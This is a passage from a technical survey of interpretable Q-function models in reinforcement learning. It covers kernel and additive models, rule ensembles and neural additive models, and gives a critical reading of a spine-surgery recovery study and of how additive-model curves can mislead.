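Suppose the warehouse robot's model has stored the state "20% charge, five aisles" with a weight of −3 for work, and the widths are 30 percentage points of charge and two aisles. At five aisles from the charger, a drop in charge from 50% to 20% lowers this term by 1.18, from −1.82 to −3.00. At one aisle, the same drop lowers it by only 0.16. The effect of charge depends on distance, so no single curve can show it. Averaging over distance would give a main effect for charge, as in the functional ANOVA decomposition. With many features, though, the remainder contains interactions among all of them at once, which curves and heatmaps cannot display.

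Tolstaya, Stump and colleagues (2021), in *Composable Learning with Sparse Kernel Representations*, used such expansions to steer a wheeled robot around obstacles. The state consists of five laser range readings, and the action is a turning speed. Because the action is continuous, finding the highest Q would normally require a search at every step. They avoid the search by assuming that Q is quadratic in the action. For a single action variable, their model is

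$$Q(s,a) = V(s) - \tfrac12 L(s)^2\,(a - \pi(s))^2.$$

This $Q$ is a sum of two parts, but both depend on all five readings. The second part is never positive and equals zero at $a = \pi(s)$, so $\pi(s)$ is the greedy action. The functions $V$, $\pi$ and $L$ are each a kernel expansion over past states.

After every update, the algorithm discards stored states whose removal reduces accuracy only slightly. In the simplest of four simulated environments, fewer than 250 remained at the end of training, and the trained policies for all four environments had no crashes in testing. Tolstaya and colleagues give no neural network score to compare with these results. A person can examine where the stored states lie and how much weight each one has. The researchers use this information to merge policies trained in different environments, which feature curves alone would not allow. In each region, the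 merged policy follows the original policy with the most training data there.

Vu and Slavakis (2025) point out in *Online Reinforcement Learning via Sparse Gaussian Mixture Model Q-Functions* that kernel models typically grow with the data, and that thinning them out often reduces their accuracy. Their model starts with a fixed number of Gaussians and learns the centre and shape of each, so the centres need not coincide with observed states. Each Gaussian also has a weight for every action.

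To remove unnecessary Gaussians, the method writes each weight as a product of three numbers, $w = v_1v_2v_3$, and penalises the sum of their squares. The smallest such sum for a given $w$ is $3|w|^{2/3}$. A single weight of 1 has a penalty of 3, while two weights of 0.5 have a penalty of 1.89 each, or 3.78 together. The penalty therefore favours a few large weights over many small ones, but the function being minimised remains smooth.

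On lunar lander, a simulated landing task with eight state features and four actions, this cut the number of Gaussians from 500 to 18. Each Gaussian has eight parameters for its centre, 36 for its shape and four weights, so 18 Gaussians have 864 parameters. The comparison included a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that outputs one Q-value per action. It has two hidden layers of 512 units and about 269,000 parameters.

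Vu and Slavakis report performance as learning curves. On acrobot, where a two-link arm must swing its free end upwards, the model with 500 Gaussians learned quickly and the DQN was competitive. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate value, settled on a worse policy. On lunar lander, the Gaussian model outperformed both DQN and PPO, and the DQN never reached the target reward. The Gaussian model kept its performance after sparsification, whereas very small networks did well on acrobot but poorly on lunar lander. Vu and Slavakis varied network sizes but give only one learning rate for each type, so poor tuning may explain part of the gap.

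There are only eighteen terms, but each depends on all eight features. The published plot projects the Gaussians onto the lander's horizontal and vertical position, so it doesn't show how each one depends on velocity, tilt, rotation and contact with the ground.

### Additive kernels

The same machinery returns feature components if the kernel is itself a sum:

$$k(s,s') = \sum_j k_j(s_j, s_j') + \sum_{j<l} k_j(s_j, s_j')\,k_l(s_l, s_l').$$

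Inserting this into the kernel expansion and changing the order of summation gives

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_j \underbrace{\sum_n w_{n,a}\,k_j(s_j^{(n)}, s_j)}_{f_{j,a}(s_j)} + \sum_{j<l} \underbrace{\sum_n w_{n,a}\,k_j(s_j^{(n)}, s_j)\,k_l(s_l^{(n)}, s_l)}_{f_{jl,a}(s_j,\,s_l)}.$$

Each inner sum is now a component in one or two features. In the robot example, when charge drops from 50% to 20%, the main-effect part of the stored state's term falls by 1.18 at every distance. The pairwise part accounts for the rest of the change, which varies with distance. An *additive Gaussian process* uses a kernel of this kind in a probabilistic regression. It treats every component as an unknown random function, so each curve has its own uncertainty band.

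With 1,000 stored states, the model has 1,000 weights per action, whether the kernel contains only ten main effects or all 45 pairs as well. But all components share these weights, so the fit cannot adjust one curve independently of the others. Multiplying each part of the kernel by its own scale allows some independent adjustment, and a scale of zero removes a component.

In the basic additive kernel, pairwise terms can still contain main effects. An *orthogonal additive kernel* prevents this by centring each one-feature kernel before forming the products:

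$$\tilde k_j(x,x') = k_j(x,x') - \frac{m_j(x)\,m_j(x')}{c_j}.$$

Here $m_j(x)$ is the average similarity between $x$ and the feature's possible values, and $c_j$ is the average of $m_j$. Averaging $\tilde k_j$ over $x$ gives $m_j(x') - c_j m_j(x')/c_j = 0$. Every main effect therefore averages to zero, and every pairwise term averages to zero over either feature. If the features are independent under the reference distribution, these terms form the functional ANOVA decomposition, and the fitted model needs no purification.

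The earlier function $2s_1s_2$ is a convenient check. Let each feature be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let $k_j$ equal 1 for matching values and 0 otherwise. Then $m_j$ and $c_j$ are both ½, and $\tilde k_j$ is +½ for a match and −½ for a mismatch. With one stored state at (1,1), the function is $2k_1k_2$. Since $k_j = ½ + \tilde k_j$,

$$2k_1k_2 = \tfrac12 + \tilde k_1 + \tilde k_2 + 2\tilde k_1\tilde k_2,$$

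which reproduces the constant, the two main effects and the pairwise term in the earlier table.

Tolstaya and colleagues use Gaussians over the whole state, as do Vu and Slavakis, so their scores don't indicate how well an additive kernel would perform against a neural approximator.

### GAMs as the regression step

Medical statisticians use a version of Q-learning to choose a short sequence of treatments. *Who will benefit from antidepressants in the acute treatment of bipolar depression?*, a reanalysis of trial data, describes it as an extension of regression to decisions in several stages, working backwards from the last. With two stages, the analyst first regresses the final outcome on the patient's history and the second treatment. If the fitted model predicts an outcome of 6 for a patient under drug A and 8 under drug B, the analyst uses 8 as that patient's response in the next regression,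 whichever drug the patient received. That regression relates these responses to the earlier history and the first treatment. The analyst doesn't need to solve for a fixed point because the process ends after two decisions.

Any regression model can fill these steps. *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* writes the Q-function for a treatment $A$ and history $H$ as

$$Q(H,A) = A\,C(H) + m(H).$$

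The treatment-free term $m(H)$ is the expected outcome for a patient with history $H$ under a reference treatment coded as zero. The contrast $C(H)$ is how much the other treatment changes that expected outcome, and only this term affects which treatment is better.

Moodie, Dean and Sun (2014), in *Q-Learning*, replaced the usual linear regressions with GAMs and extended the method to yes-or-no outcomes and counts. In their simulated data, the smooth functions of two covariates lie outside the treatment terms. The second treatment, $A_2$, enters only through

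$$A_2(\gamma_6 + \gamma_7 O_2 + \gamma_8 A_1),$$

where $A_2$, the first treatment $A_1$ and the intermediate observation $O_2$ are each −1 or +1. The best $A_2$ has the same sign as the bracket. For example, with coefficients of 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1 and a first treatment of +1, the bracket is 0.6 when $O_2 = +1$ and −0.4 when $O_2 = -1$, so the recommendation changes. The two smooth curves cancel when one compares treatments, so plotting them would not explain the recommendation. To get curves that do, one would have to put smooth functions into the contrast.

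The curves still matter for estimation because, in observational data, a covariate may affect both the treatment a patient gets and the outcome. If the true relationship is curved and the model fits a straight line, some of the error can end up in the estimated treatment effect. In Moodie and colleagues' simulations, the GAM version typically had less bias and a smaller mean squared error than linear Q-learning and common propensity-score methods, which model each patient's probability of treatment. Its confidence intervals also contained the true value more reliably. The comparisons did not include a neural network.

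A yes-or-no outcome again requires a link function, since the sum of curves gives log-odds. First-stage values require an average over what might happen next, and the appendix to the study moves that average inside the logistic function, which is only approximately correct. If the log-odds of success at the second stage are equally likely to be 0 or 2, the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.88, and their average is 0.69. Averaging the log-odds first gives 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73. The first-stage values that the appendix derives as the truth are therefore approximations. More generally, a model that is additive in log-odds at one stage need not be additive in log-odds at the stage before.

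### Boosted trees with one or two features

Boosting builds a model from many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the previous trees. Suppose the robot's charge should contribute −2.0 at 20%, +0.5 at 50% and +1.5 at 80%. The best single split is between 20% and 50%, with predictions of −2.0 below and +1.0 above. Boosting usually adds only a fraction of each tree, say half, which gives −1.0, +0.5 and +0.5. The remaining errors are −1.0, 0 and +1.0. A second tree that splits between 50% and 80% brings the total to −1.25, +0.25 and +1.0, and further trees reduce the remaining errors.

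Both trees use only charge, so their sum is a step function of charge. If every tree uses a single feature, the whole model is a GAM, however many trees it has. Trees with two features add pairwise terms, which appear as heatmaps made of rectangles. A two-level tree can use three features, because its two branches may split on different ones. It is still a sum of pairwise terms, because no path uses more than two features.

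In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Neural Additive Models for Inventory Management*, Siems, Schambach and colleagues (2023) write that boosted trees replaced splines in generalized additive models (GAMs) and do better in many applications. The works they cite concern ordinary prediction, where the regression targets stay fixed. Boosted trees can also be fitted to Q by using the reward plus the discounted highest current estimate at the next state as the target, and refitting the trees each time the targets are recomputed. The trees' advantage may not carry over to Q-learning, because the targets change as the model is refitted. Siems and colleagues did not test a boosted Q-function.

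### Additive rule ensembles

A rule such as "if charge is below 30% and the charger is at least four aisles away, subtract 0.8" corresponds to one path through a tree. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles*, write Q for each action as a weighted sum of such rules:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i \beta_{a,i}\,\phi_{a,i}(s).$$

Each $\phi_{a,i}$ equals 1 if all the conditions of its rule hold and 0 otherwise. A rule can use more than two features. Several rules in the blackjack model use all three of the game's features: the player's total, the dealer's card and whether the player has an ace that can count as 11.

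The method selects rules by *orthogonal gradient boosting*, which recomputes the weights of all the rules after adding each one and takes this into account when choosing the next. Suppose an existing rule covers records 1 and 2 out of four, and the only remaining error is on record 3. A new rule covering only record 3 would fix it, and so would a rule covering records 1, 2 and 3, once the existing rule's weight is adjusted. A criterion that divides a rule's match with the error by the square root of the number of records it covers gives these rules scores of 1 and 0.58. Orthogonal gradient boosting first removes whatever the existing rules can already express, which leaves only record 3 in both cases, so both rules score 1. The method can therefore choose a broad rule with few conditions where the other criterion would select a narrow one.

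During training, the algorithm stores records of its experience and draws small random batches from them. It computes targets with an older copy of the model, which it replaces at fixed intervals. Each action has its own set of rules, fitted to the records in which the algorithm took that action. To update a set, the algorithm removes the rule with the smallest absolute weight, refits the others, adds the best new rule and refits again, so the number of rules stays constant. It repeats this until the loss stops falling or it reaches a limit.

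Yang and colleagues tested models with ten rules per action in seven environments and averaged the results over ten runs. Postman is their own delivery game, played on grids of three sizes. The last column contains scores for ordinary tabular Q-learning.

| Environment | Rule ensemble | DQN | Q-table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | −147.65 | −147.51 | −148.99 |
| Cliff Walk | −13.00 | −13.00 | −13.00 |
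| Taxi | −21.49 | 3.27 | 10.60 |
| Blackjack | 0.464 | 0.464 | 0.464 |
| Postman, 4×4 | 34.25 | 22.95 | 34.83 |
| Postman, 5×5 | 32.51 | 33.84 | 35.75 |
| Postman, 7×7 | 28.60 | 27.26 | 28.23 |

Yang and colleagues claim in the abstract that the ensembles match or exceed representative models, including DQN. The ensembles clearly failed to do so on Taxi, where the system must pick up a passenger and drive to a destination, and the researchers attribute this to the fixed number of rules. Scores were close in most of the other environments. The rules did better on the smallest Postman grid, although the DQN's results there varied widely between runs. A plain table did about as well as the rules or better in all seven environments, so the tests give little information about problems too large for a table.

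In tests on Mountain Car with five to 50 rules per action, reward was highest with ten rules, but the success rate was highest with 50.

The paper also includes convergence results, but they don't cover these small models. The cited theorem requires $k + 1 \ge k_0(1 + 16/\lambda^2)$ for an ensemble of $k$ rules to match the best ensemble of $k_0$ rules, where $\lambda$ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. At $\lambda = 1$, matching even a single rule takes 16 rules. The theorem also concerns convergence to fixed targets, whereas Q-learning keeps changing them.

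In Mountain Car, a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill on the right. The task has only two features, position and velocity, so one heatmap per action shows the entire Q-function. One rule subtracts 28.2 from the value of accelerating right whenever the car isn't moving right, which makes sense because the car needs to build momentum first.

A single rule is easy to misread because the decision depends on how the total for sticking (taking no more cards) compares with the total for hitting (taking another). One rule in the blackjack model subtracts 0.538 from sticking if the dealer shows at least 9 and the player has at most 20. Yang and colleagues interpret it as suggesting that a player with 20 might do better to hit, but another rule adds 0.349 to sticking on 20. The rules overlap and are not centred, so their individual weights have the same problem as the weight of −1.3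 for stepping towards a prize in the monster game.

### Neural additive models and an inventory policy

A neural additive model is a GAM in which a small neural network computes each curve. Gradient descent can train all the networks together, so the model can replace a standard network in most deep reinforcement-learning algorithms. Each small network is no easier to understand internally than any other, but it has only one input, so a plot of its output over the feature's range describes it completely. After training, a lookup table can replace each network.

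Siems and colleagues used this model to manage a simulated supply chain with three stages. Its inputs are the three current stock levels and the three order quantities from each of the last ten steps, 33 features in all. Its outputs are the next three order quantities, so it has 99 curves, one for each feature and output. To save parameters, the outputs share 30 small networks per feature, and each output uses its own weighted sum of them.

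The system was trained with PPO, and only its policy network is additive. The value network, which PPO uses during training to judge whether an action turned out better than expected, is an ordinary network that takes all 33 features at once. The curves therefore show how much the system orders, but not how much an extra unit of stock is worth in the long run, which an additive Q would show.

In one trained policy, a large recent order at the stage closest to the customer raises the next order there, up to a plateau. Siems and colleagues suspect that large recent orders indicate a backlog of unmet demand. A large order seven steps earlier lowers the next one, which would help prevent overstocking. The plots shade each range by how often the system encountered it, so readers can see which parts of a curve are based on little experience.

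The main test ran 20 trained copies of each type of policy 50 times each, with 60 steps per run, as in training. The additive policy earned 793 and the ordinary network 730. Both figures are interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the runs, and their confidence intervals do not overlap. The additive policy also did better under sudden surges in demand.

Two results in the appendix favour the ordinary network. Siems and colleagues ran the same policies for up to 420 steps, and the additive policies eventually stopped making a profit while the ordinary ones remained stable. They suggest that a stable policy may require interactions between features, but call this speculative. They also retrained both types on simulations that included a demand surge. This made both worse, and in the test without a surge the additive policy earned 321 against 606 for the ordinary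 network. Those figures come from only five training runs per type. Even so, the additive policies' lead in 60-step runs does not show that a sum of single-feature curves suits a warehouse that operates all year.

### Terms for agents and pairs of agents

In Liu, Zhu and Chen (2023), in *NA2Q*, the inputs to the additive model are themselves action values. Their setting is a team whose members, called agents, share one reward. Each agent $i$ has a recurrent neural network that estimates its own value $Q_i$ from what it has observed and done. The team's value is

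$$Q_{\text{tot}} = f_0(s) + \sum_i \alpha_i f_i(Q_i) + \sum_{i<j} \alpha_{ij} f_{ij}(Q_i, Q_j).$$

The functions $f_i$ and $f_{ij}$ are small neural networks. There are six of them for three agents and 55 for ten. The weights $\alpha$, called credits, are positive and add up to 1. They depend on the current state and on a summary of each agent's observations.

Liu and colleagues plot $\alpha_i f_i(Q_i)$ against $Q_i$ for each agent and use heatmaps for pairs of agents. These plots show how an agent's own value enters the team's value, but not which of its observations produced that value. The height of each curve also depends on the agent's credit $\alpha_i$, which varies by state. If $f_i(Q_i)$ is 2, the agent contributes 0.04 in a state where its credit is 0.02 and 0.4 where its credit is 0.2. The curves slope upward by design, because the method forces the weights inside the networks that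 produce them to be non-negative. This lets each agent choose its best action separately while ensuring that the team's choice is still the best one under $Q_{\text{tot}}$.

The pairwise terms can be informative in a single situation. In a foraging game where agents must sometimes cooperate to collect food, two agents had individual credits of 0.02 and 0.03, while their pair had 0.10. In a battle from the video game StarCraft, one agent made a large contribution of 1.089 while luring enemies away from its teammates. Over many battles, most of this agent's contributions were negative, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its early deaths in that role.

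A separate network highlights parts of each agent's observation to show what the agent attends to. This network is trained partly to reconstruct the observation from as few highlighted parts as possible. The highlights are not terms of $Q_i$, so adding them up does not recover it.

Liu and colleagues compared NA2Q with nine other neural-network methods for teams, in two foraging tasks and 12 StarCraft scenarios. Averaged over five runs, NA2Q was at or near the top in almost all the StarCraft scenarios, with its clearest lead in one of the hardest. In the foraging tasks it was roughly level with two of the other methods. Performance also rose as they added terms for pairs of agents, and then for groups of three, to the terms for single agents. Since NA2Q computes every agent's value with an ordinary network, these scores are evidence about how to combine agents' values, but not about how much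 performance is lost by replacing a neural approximator with feature curves.

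## What did the fitted curves show in a study of recovery from spine surgery?

Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues fitted their model to records from 67 patients who had spine surgery at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and joined the study between 2016 and 2020. They wanted to learn how much a patient should move after surgery and how this should depend on the patient's condition. In every main-effect plot with two actions, the action with the higher value is walking more than before the operation. The data can't show whether walking more would have reduced these patients' pain.

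### The patients, the actions and the reward

The patients, half of them women, had a median age of 57. They installed a research app called Beiwe, which sampled their phones' location and motion sensors throughout the day. Every day at 5 p.m., they received a one-question survey on their pain over the last 24 hours, with a scale from 0 (no pain) to 10 (the worst imaginable).

Each time step in the decision problem is one day. The state has nine features, of which the paper lists eight: age, days since surgery, hours at home, distance travelled, maximum distance from home, radius of gyration (a measure of how widely a person moves around), average walking cadence and hours spent not moving. In one version of the model, the action is whether the patient's daily step count is above or below their own median from before surgery, and in the other it is the step count itself.

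The reward is the negative of the pain score, so higher is better. It ranges from −10 on the worst possible day to 0 on a day without pain. With a discount factor of 0.5, a patient whose pain stays at 4 has a Q of −4/(1 − 0.5) = −8, and the lowest possible Q is −20. The first three days carry 87.5% of the total weight, so Q mostly reflects pain over the next few days, although Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues describe it as long-term pain.

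The study used the first 60 days after surgery and excluded patients with less than five days of follow-up, as well as days with missing features or pain scores. This left 1,409 daily transitions, about 21 per patient, or roughly a third of the 60-day window. The median patient answered 59% of the pain surveys. Some patients may skip surveys because they feel terrible and others because they have recovered, and either would distort the remaining records.

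### One curve for each action

For the two-action version, Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues fitted a separate model for each candidate variable (age, days since surgery, time at home and distance travelled). Each main-effect plot has two curves, one for days above the patient's baseline and one for days below it. A curve's height at, say, day 10 is the model's average Q for that action on that day. As with the robot, only the vertical gap between the curves affects the choice of action.

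The plots also show the observed rewards as points. Each point is a daily score, while the curves estimate a discounted sum of these scores over many days. A patient with constant pain of 4 contributes points at −4 but has a Q of −8, so a correct curve does not have to pass through the points.

| Candidate variable | Observed behaviour | Improved policy |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Highest values for the youngest and oldest patients | Similar trend, smaller effects |
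| Days since surgery | Largest gap between the actions just after surgery | Similar trend, smaller effects |
| Time at home | Value falls as time at home increases | Similar trend, smaller effects |
| Distance travelled | Flat up to 150 km a day, then rising | Similar trend |

Under the observed behaviour, the curve for above-baseline days is the higher one in all four plots, at every value of the candidate variable.

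Although the study has 1,409 records, the age curve is effectively a comparison of only 67 people, because a patient's age hardly changes in 60 days. An appendix to an earlier version of the paper gives a bandwidth of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. At that bandwidth, if the patients' ages were spread evenly, each point on the curve would depend on the equivalent of about eight patients. There are probably fewer at the youngest and oldest ages, where the curve rises.

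The rise in the distance curve is also doubtful. On three quarters of days, patients travelled less than about 62 km, so trips beyond 150 km must be rare. Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues suggest survivorship bias as an explanation, since a few patients reported minimal pain during periods of heavy travel. The group penalty may also contribute, because it pulls estimates based on few records towards zero, which here means no pain. The distance model is the only one of the four with a penalty above zero in the earlier version's settings, although a penalty that small would matter only where there are very few nearby records.

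### Why the effects shrink under the improved policy

The improved policy comes from applying policy iteration to the estimate for the observed behaviour. Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues describe the resulting changes in the main effects as subtle. The curves keep their order and general shape, but several effects look smaller.

We should expect some shrinkage even if the estimates are perfect. Suppose exceeding the baseline lowers the same day's pain by one point and has no other effect. In the log, patients tend to repeat their habits. If someone who exceeds the baseline today always does so again, and someone who falls short always falls short again, the difference in Q between the two actions is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If an improved policy recommends more steps from tomorrow onwards in either case, the difference is only 1. It has halved although walking has the same effect on pain. A clinician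 who compared the two sets of plots could wrongly conclude that walking matters less for patients who follow the improved policy.

### Surfaces of the difference between actions

For the pairwise terms, Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues plot $f_{j,1} - f_{j,0}$, the surface for above-baseline days minus the surface for below-baseline days. A positive value at some combination of age and days since surgery adds to the case for walking more, and a negative value weakens it. The recommendation depends on the total:

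$$Q(s,1,x) - Q(s,0,x) = g_1(x) - g_0(x) + \sum_j \left[f_{j,1}(s_j,x) - f_{j,0}(s_j,x)\right].$$

In an invented example for one patient on day 10, the main effects differ by +0.8, and the surfaces contribute −0.3 for age, +0.2 for cadence, −0.4 for time spent not moving and nothing for the other features. The total is +0.3, so the policy recommends exceeding the baseline even though two of the surfaces are negative. If the difference between the main effects outweighs the surfaces in every state, the policy gives all patients the same advice every day, however much the surfaces vary.

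Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues report that, with days since surgery as the candidate variable, the age surface favours more steps throughout its range, especially for younger patients under the improved policy. This is hard to reconcile with their formulas. The splines are centred, so each action's curve for age must average zero over the logged data at any given day since surgery. The difference between two such curves also averages zero, so it cannot be positive at every age. The plot may include the gap between the main effects, or the code may centre the splines differently. Either way, readers can compare heights within the surface, but zero doesn't reliably mark where the advice changes.

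Another surface combines distance travelled with walking cadence. For long distances, it favours exceeding the baseline when cadence is slow. Under the improved policy, it also favours exceeding the baseline for fast cadences near the maximum distance. Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues suggest that walking may require more conscious control as distances increase or walking becomes harder. But the distance comes from location data, with a median of 32 km a day. The median step count is 949, less than a kilometre on foot, so most of that distance must have been covered in vehicles. We may learn something from the surface about patients who are well enough to travel, but it is weak evidence about how people control their gait on long walks.

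### Step count as a continuous action

With step count as the action, there is one main-effect curve. It rises steeply and then more slowly for the observed behaviour, roughly like a logarithm, so more steps are associated with less pain. The curve is nearly flat for the improved policy.

Repeated habits can't fully explain this change. In the example above, they doubled the effect of one day's walking, so removing them would only halve the slope, and the curve would still visibly rise. If the flat curve is right, the main effect gives almost no reason to prefer one step count over another, and the recommended number depends on the surfaces.

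A simpler explanation is that there is too little data at each grid point. For this model, the earlier version lists 20 grid points and a bandwidth of 0.001. The grid points are about 0.05 apart, so most records are too far from any of them to affect a fit. If step counts were spread evenly over the scale from 0 to 1, each fit would use the equivalent of 3.5 records. Real step counts cluster at the low end, so fits at high counts would use even fewer.

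The two versions also differ on time at home. In the two-action model, more time at home lowers the value. In the continuous model, under the observed behaviour, spending more than 15 hours at home raises it across all step counts. The models contain different pairs of features, and each surface includes its features' main effects, so the difference isn't necessarily due to a coding error. But a clinician who wanted to know whether staying at home goes with more pain would draw opposite conclusions from the two models, even though the patients are the same.

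### Learning about the model and about the patients

Inspecting the curves is useful even if they don't show causes. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, applied additive models with pairwise terms to two healthcare problems and stress that people need to be able to understand, validate and edit a learned model. In the spine study, a clinician can see that the two-action model favours more steps even right after surgery, when some patients may need to rest. The clinician can also see that the distance curve rises where there are few observations, and can object before anyone uses the policy. (Editing Q is harder than editing a risk score, because changing the value of one state makes it inconsistent with the values of the states that lead to it.)

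As evidence about patients, the curves show only that pain tended to be lower on days with more steps, after allowing for the listed features. The same pattern would appear if people walked more because they felt better. Suppose that steps have no effect on pain, and that half of all days are good days with a pain score of 3 and the rest are bad days with a score of 6. Patients exceed their baseline on 70% of good days and 20% of bad ones. Average pain is then 3.7 on above-baseline days and 5.2 on below-baseline days, a difference of 1.5 points even though walking does not reduce pain.

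The listed features do little to rule this out, because they don't include the previous day's pain, the diagnosis, the type of operation or the use of painkillers. A successful operation can both relieve pain and make it easier to walk more than before. The gap between the actions is largest just after surgery, which also fits this explanation. In the first days, perhaps only patients with minor operations or little pain exceed their old step counts.

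Timing is also a problem because the 5 p.m. survey covers the previous 24 hours. If a day's reward is that day's answer, the pain may have come before many of the steps. The daily set-up also suggests that the state includes the same day's distance, time at home and time spent not moving. If so, it includes totals that a patient can't know in the morning when deciding how much to walk, and some of them are consequences of walking. Comparing a high-step day with a low-step day that had equal hours of inactivity could therefore hide part of the effect of walking or distort it.

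### The claimed agreement with clinical knowledge

Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues argue that their results agree with clinical research. To support the benefit of early movement, they cite Burgess and Wainwright's *What Is the Evidence for Early Mobilisation in Elective Spine Surgery?* (2019), which found four studies that tested early mobilisation by itself, with 922 participants in total. In these studies, "early" meant getting out of bed in hospital on the day of surgery or the day after. The curves, by contrast, concern people who walk more than their preoperative median over the following two months.

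The outcomes also differ. The review's evidence is mainly for shorter hospital stays and fewer complications. In one non-randomised comparison, patients who walked within 24 hours stayed for 5.3 days on average, compared with 8.1 days for those who first walked after at least 48 hours. The one trial that compared pain scores after early walking had 23 patients and found no difference between the groups, although the early walkers used fewer opioids. Some programmes that combined early mobilisation with other changes in care reported better pain control, but Burgess and Wainwright, who call the evidence limited, note that nobody can separate the effect of mobilisation from that of the other changes.

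*Extubation-to-First Mobilisation Interval in Major Spine Surgery*, an observational study of 267 patients, also measures in hours how long patients took to first get out of bed, and the mean was 14.9 hours. The study is more relevant to hospital routines than to daily step targets at home.

The support for the age curve is weaker still. Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues say that it fits clinical studies in which pain sensitivity peaks in mid-life, but the paper they cite, *The Effects of Age on Pain Sensitivity* (Yezierski, 2012), reviews pre-clinical research on animals. Some of the studies it covers found that sensitivity increased with age, while others found that it decreased or stayed the same, so almost any age curve would agree with some of them.

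The curves' agreement with clinical expectations makes gross errors, such as a reversed sign in the reward, less likely. It doesn't show that walking reduced pain, because people who feel better and therefore walk more would produce the same curves.

### Uncertainty and the proposed remedies

The published curves have no confidence intervals, and Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues warn against treating the results as significant without a thorough analysis of uncertainty. This warning is important because the model is large relative to the data. The two-action version uses ten splines per feature and, with nine features, has 81 coefficients per action, or 162 in total, at each grid point. With a bandwidth of 0.05 and an evenly spread candidate variable, each fit uses the equivalent of about 177 records. In three of the four models, the selected penalty was zero, so the group penalty did not simplify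 the fit.

Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues selected these settings by fitting to 80% of the patients and predicting immediate rewards for the other 20%, about 13 people. They set the discount factor to zero for this check, so it did not test the part of Q that depends on later days.

The researchers hope to add interval estimates in future work. They adapted a regression method by Lu, Kolar and Liu that provides confidence bands for ordinary additive models, but bands for Q would also have to account for the estimated values of later states. A rough alternative is to refit the model many times on resampled data, drawing whole patients rather than single days because days from the same patient resemble each other. If the rise in the age curve disappeared whenever two or three patients dropped out of the sample, clinicians would know not to rely on it.

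Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues suggest keeping the improved policy close to observed behaviour or starting from physicians' advice. Either would address the policy's tendency to favour actions with little data. They also mention methods that account for uncertainty and choose lower-risk policies. None of these remedies would remove the bias that arises if patients walk more because they feel better. The researchers also want to add gender, race, diagnosis and medication use to the model. Diagnosis and medication could account for some of the differences between patients, but not for one patient's good and bad days. The researchers never tried the improved policy on patients. A trial that randomly assigned daily step targets would test the effect of the advice directly.

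## When do the curves mislead?

The curves could mislead even if a trial had assigned the spine patients' step counts at random. The same Q can produce very different plots, and a correct plot can still lead readers to a wrong explanation of the policy's choices.

### Main effects hidden in pairwise terms

A heatmap for two features can represent any curve in either feature, so a fitted model may put part of a main effect into a pairwise term. In the robot example, the charge curve for work was −2.0 at 20% charge, +0.5 at 50% and +1.5 at 80%. Suppose a fitting algorithm flips the sign of this curve, giving +2.0, −0.5 and −1.5, and compensates by adding −4.0, +1.0 and +3.0 to the three charge rows of the heatmap. Q stays the same in every state, but anyone who looks only at the curve will think work is worth less when the battery is fuller.

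The purification procedure of Lengerich and colleagues undoes this by moving the row averages back into the charge curve, which returns to −2.0, +0.5 and +1.5. *Using Model-Based Trees with Boosting to Fit Low-Order Functional ANOVA Models* (2022) describes another method, which fits a sum of two spline curves to the values of the pairwise term, subtracts the curves from the term and adds them to the main effects.

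Real models need this correction. Lengerich and colleagues trained boosted trees on California house prices, and the heatmap for latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. This happened because of the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco. The latitude of Los Angeles and the longitude of San Francisco meet in the ocean, so main effects left in the heatmap can add up there. Purification removed the problem. In models trained to mimic COMPAS, a risk score that guides US bail decisions, many of the boosted trees' main effects had the opposite sign to those of other additive models before purification. After purification, the trees agreed with the other models much better.

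Fitting the main effects first and the pairwise terms afterwards reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In a model fitted this way to predict deaths in intensive care, purification hardly changed the age curve but did change the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a blood test that appears in many of the pairwise terms. Some purified curves were also more jagged than the originals. Since purification leaves every prediction unchanged, that noise must already have been in the heatmaps, where it was harder to see.

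For an additive Q, the analyst should also use the same weights for every action. The weights affect the slopes of the main effects, so purifying each action's model with only that action's records could give two actions different main effects even when their Q-values are identical.

### Correlated features and concurvity

Purification can separate two features only if the data contain enough different combinations of them. Suppose $s_1$ and $s_2$ are each 0 or 1 and always equal. Then $2s_1s_2$, $2s_1$, $2s_2$, $s_1+s_2$ and $10s_1 - 8s_2$ agree on every record, even though the last has one steeply rising curve and one steeply falling curve. More data of the same kind cannot show which formula is right, because the formulas differ only where the features differ. At $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = 0$, they give 0, 2, 0, 1 and 10.

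A new policy can easily reach states where two features no longer vary together as they did in the log. If a robot's old controller let it go far from the charger only with a full battery, charge and distance rise together in the log. When a new policy sends the robot far away on a low battery, the policy's estimated values depend on how the fit happened to divide the combined effect between the two features.

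*Concurvity* is the general form of this problem: on the available data, curves in the other features can reproduce one feature's curve. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define perfect concurvity as the existence of a constant and functions $g_j$, not all zero, with

$$c_0 + \sum_j g_j(s_j) = 0$$

for every record. Adding any multiple of this sum to a model changes its curves but none of its predictions on those records. A table of correlations between the features can miss it. In one of their examples, $s_1$ follows a standard normal distribution and $s_2 = |s_1|$. The correlation is zero, yet $|s_1| - s_2 = 0$ for every record.

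The patient data probably have this problem too. Distance travelled, maximum distance from home and radius of gyration all rise when a patient goes on a long trip, so a model could attribute the trip's effect to any of them. Small samples make the problem worse. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that even a linear model has exact dependencies of this kind if it has more features than observations. In a spline model, every spline counts as a feature, so KSH-LSPI's fits at a narrow bandwidth can have far more coefficients than there are nearby records. The data then can't determine all the coefficients, and the fit depends on the penalty to choose among the possible values.

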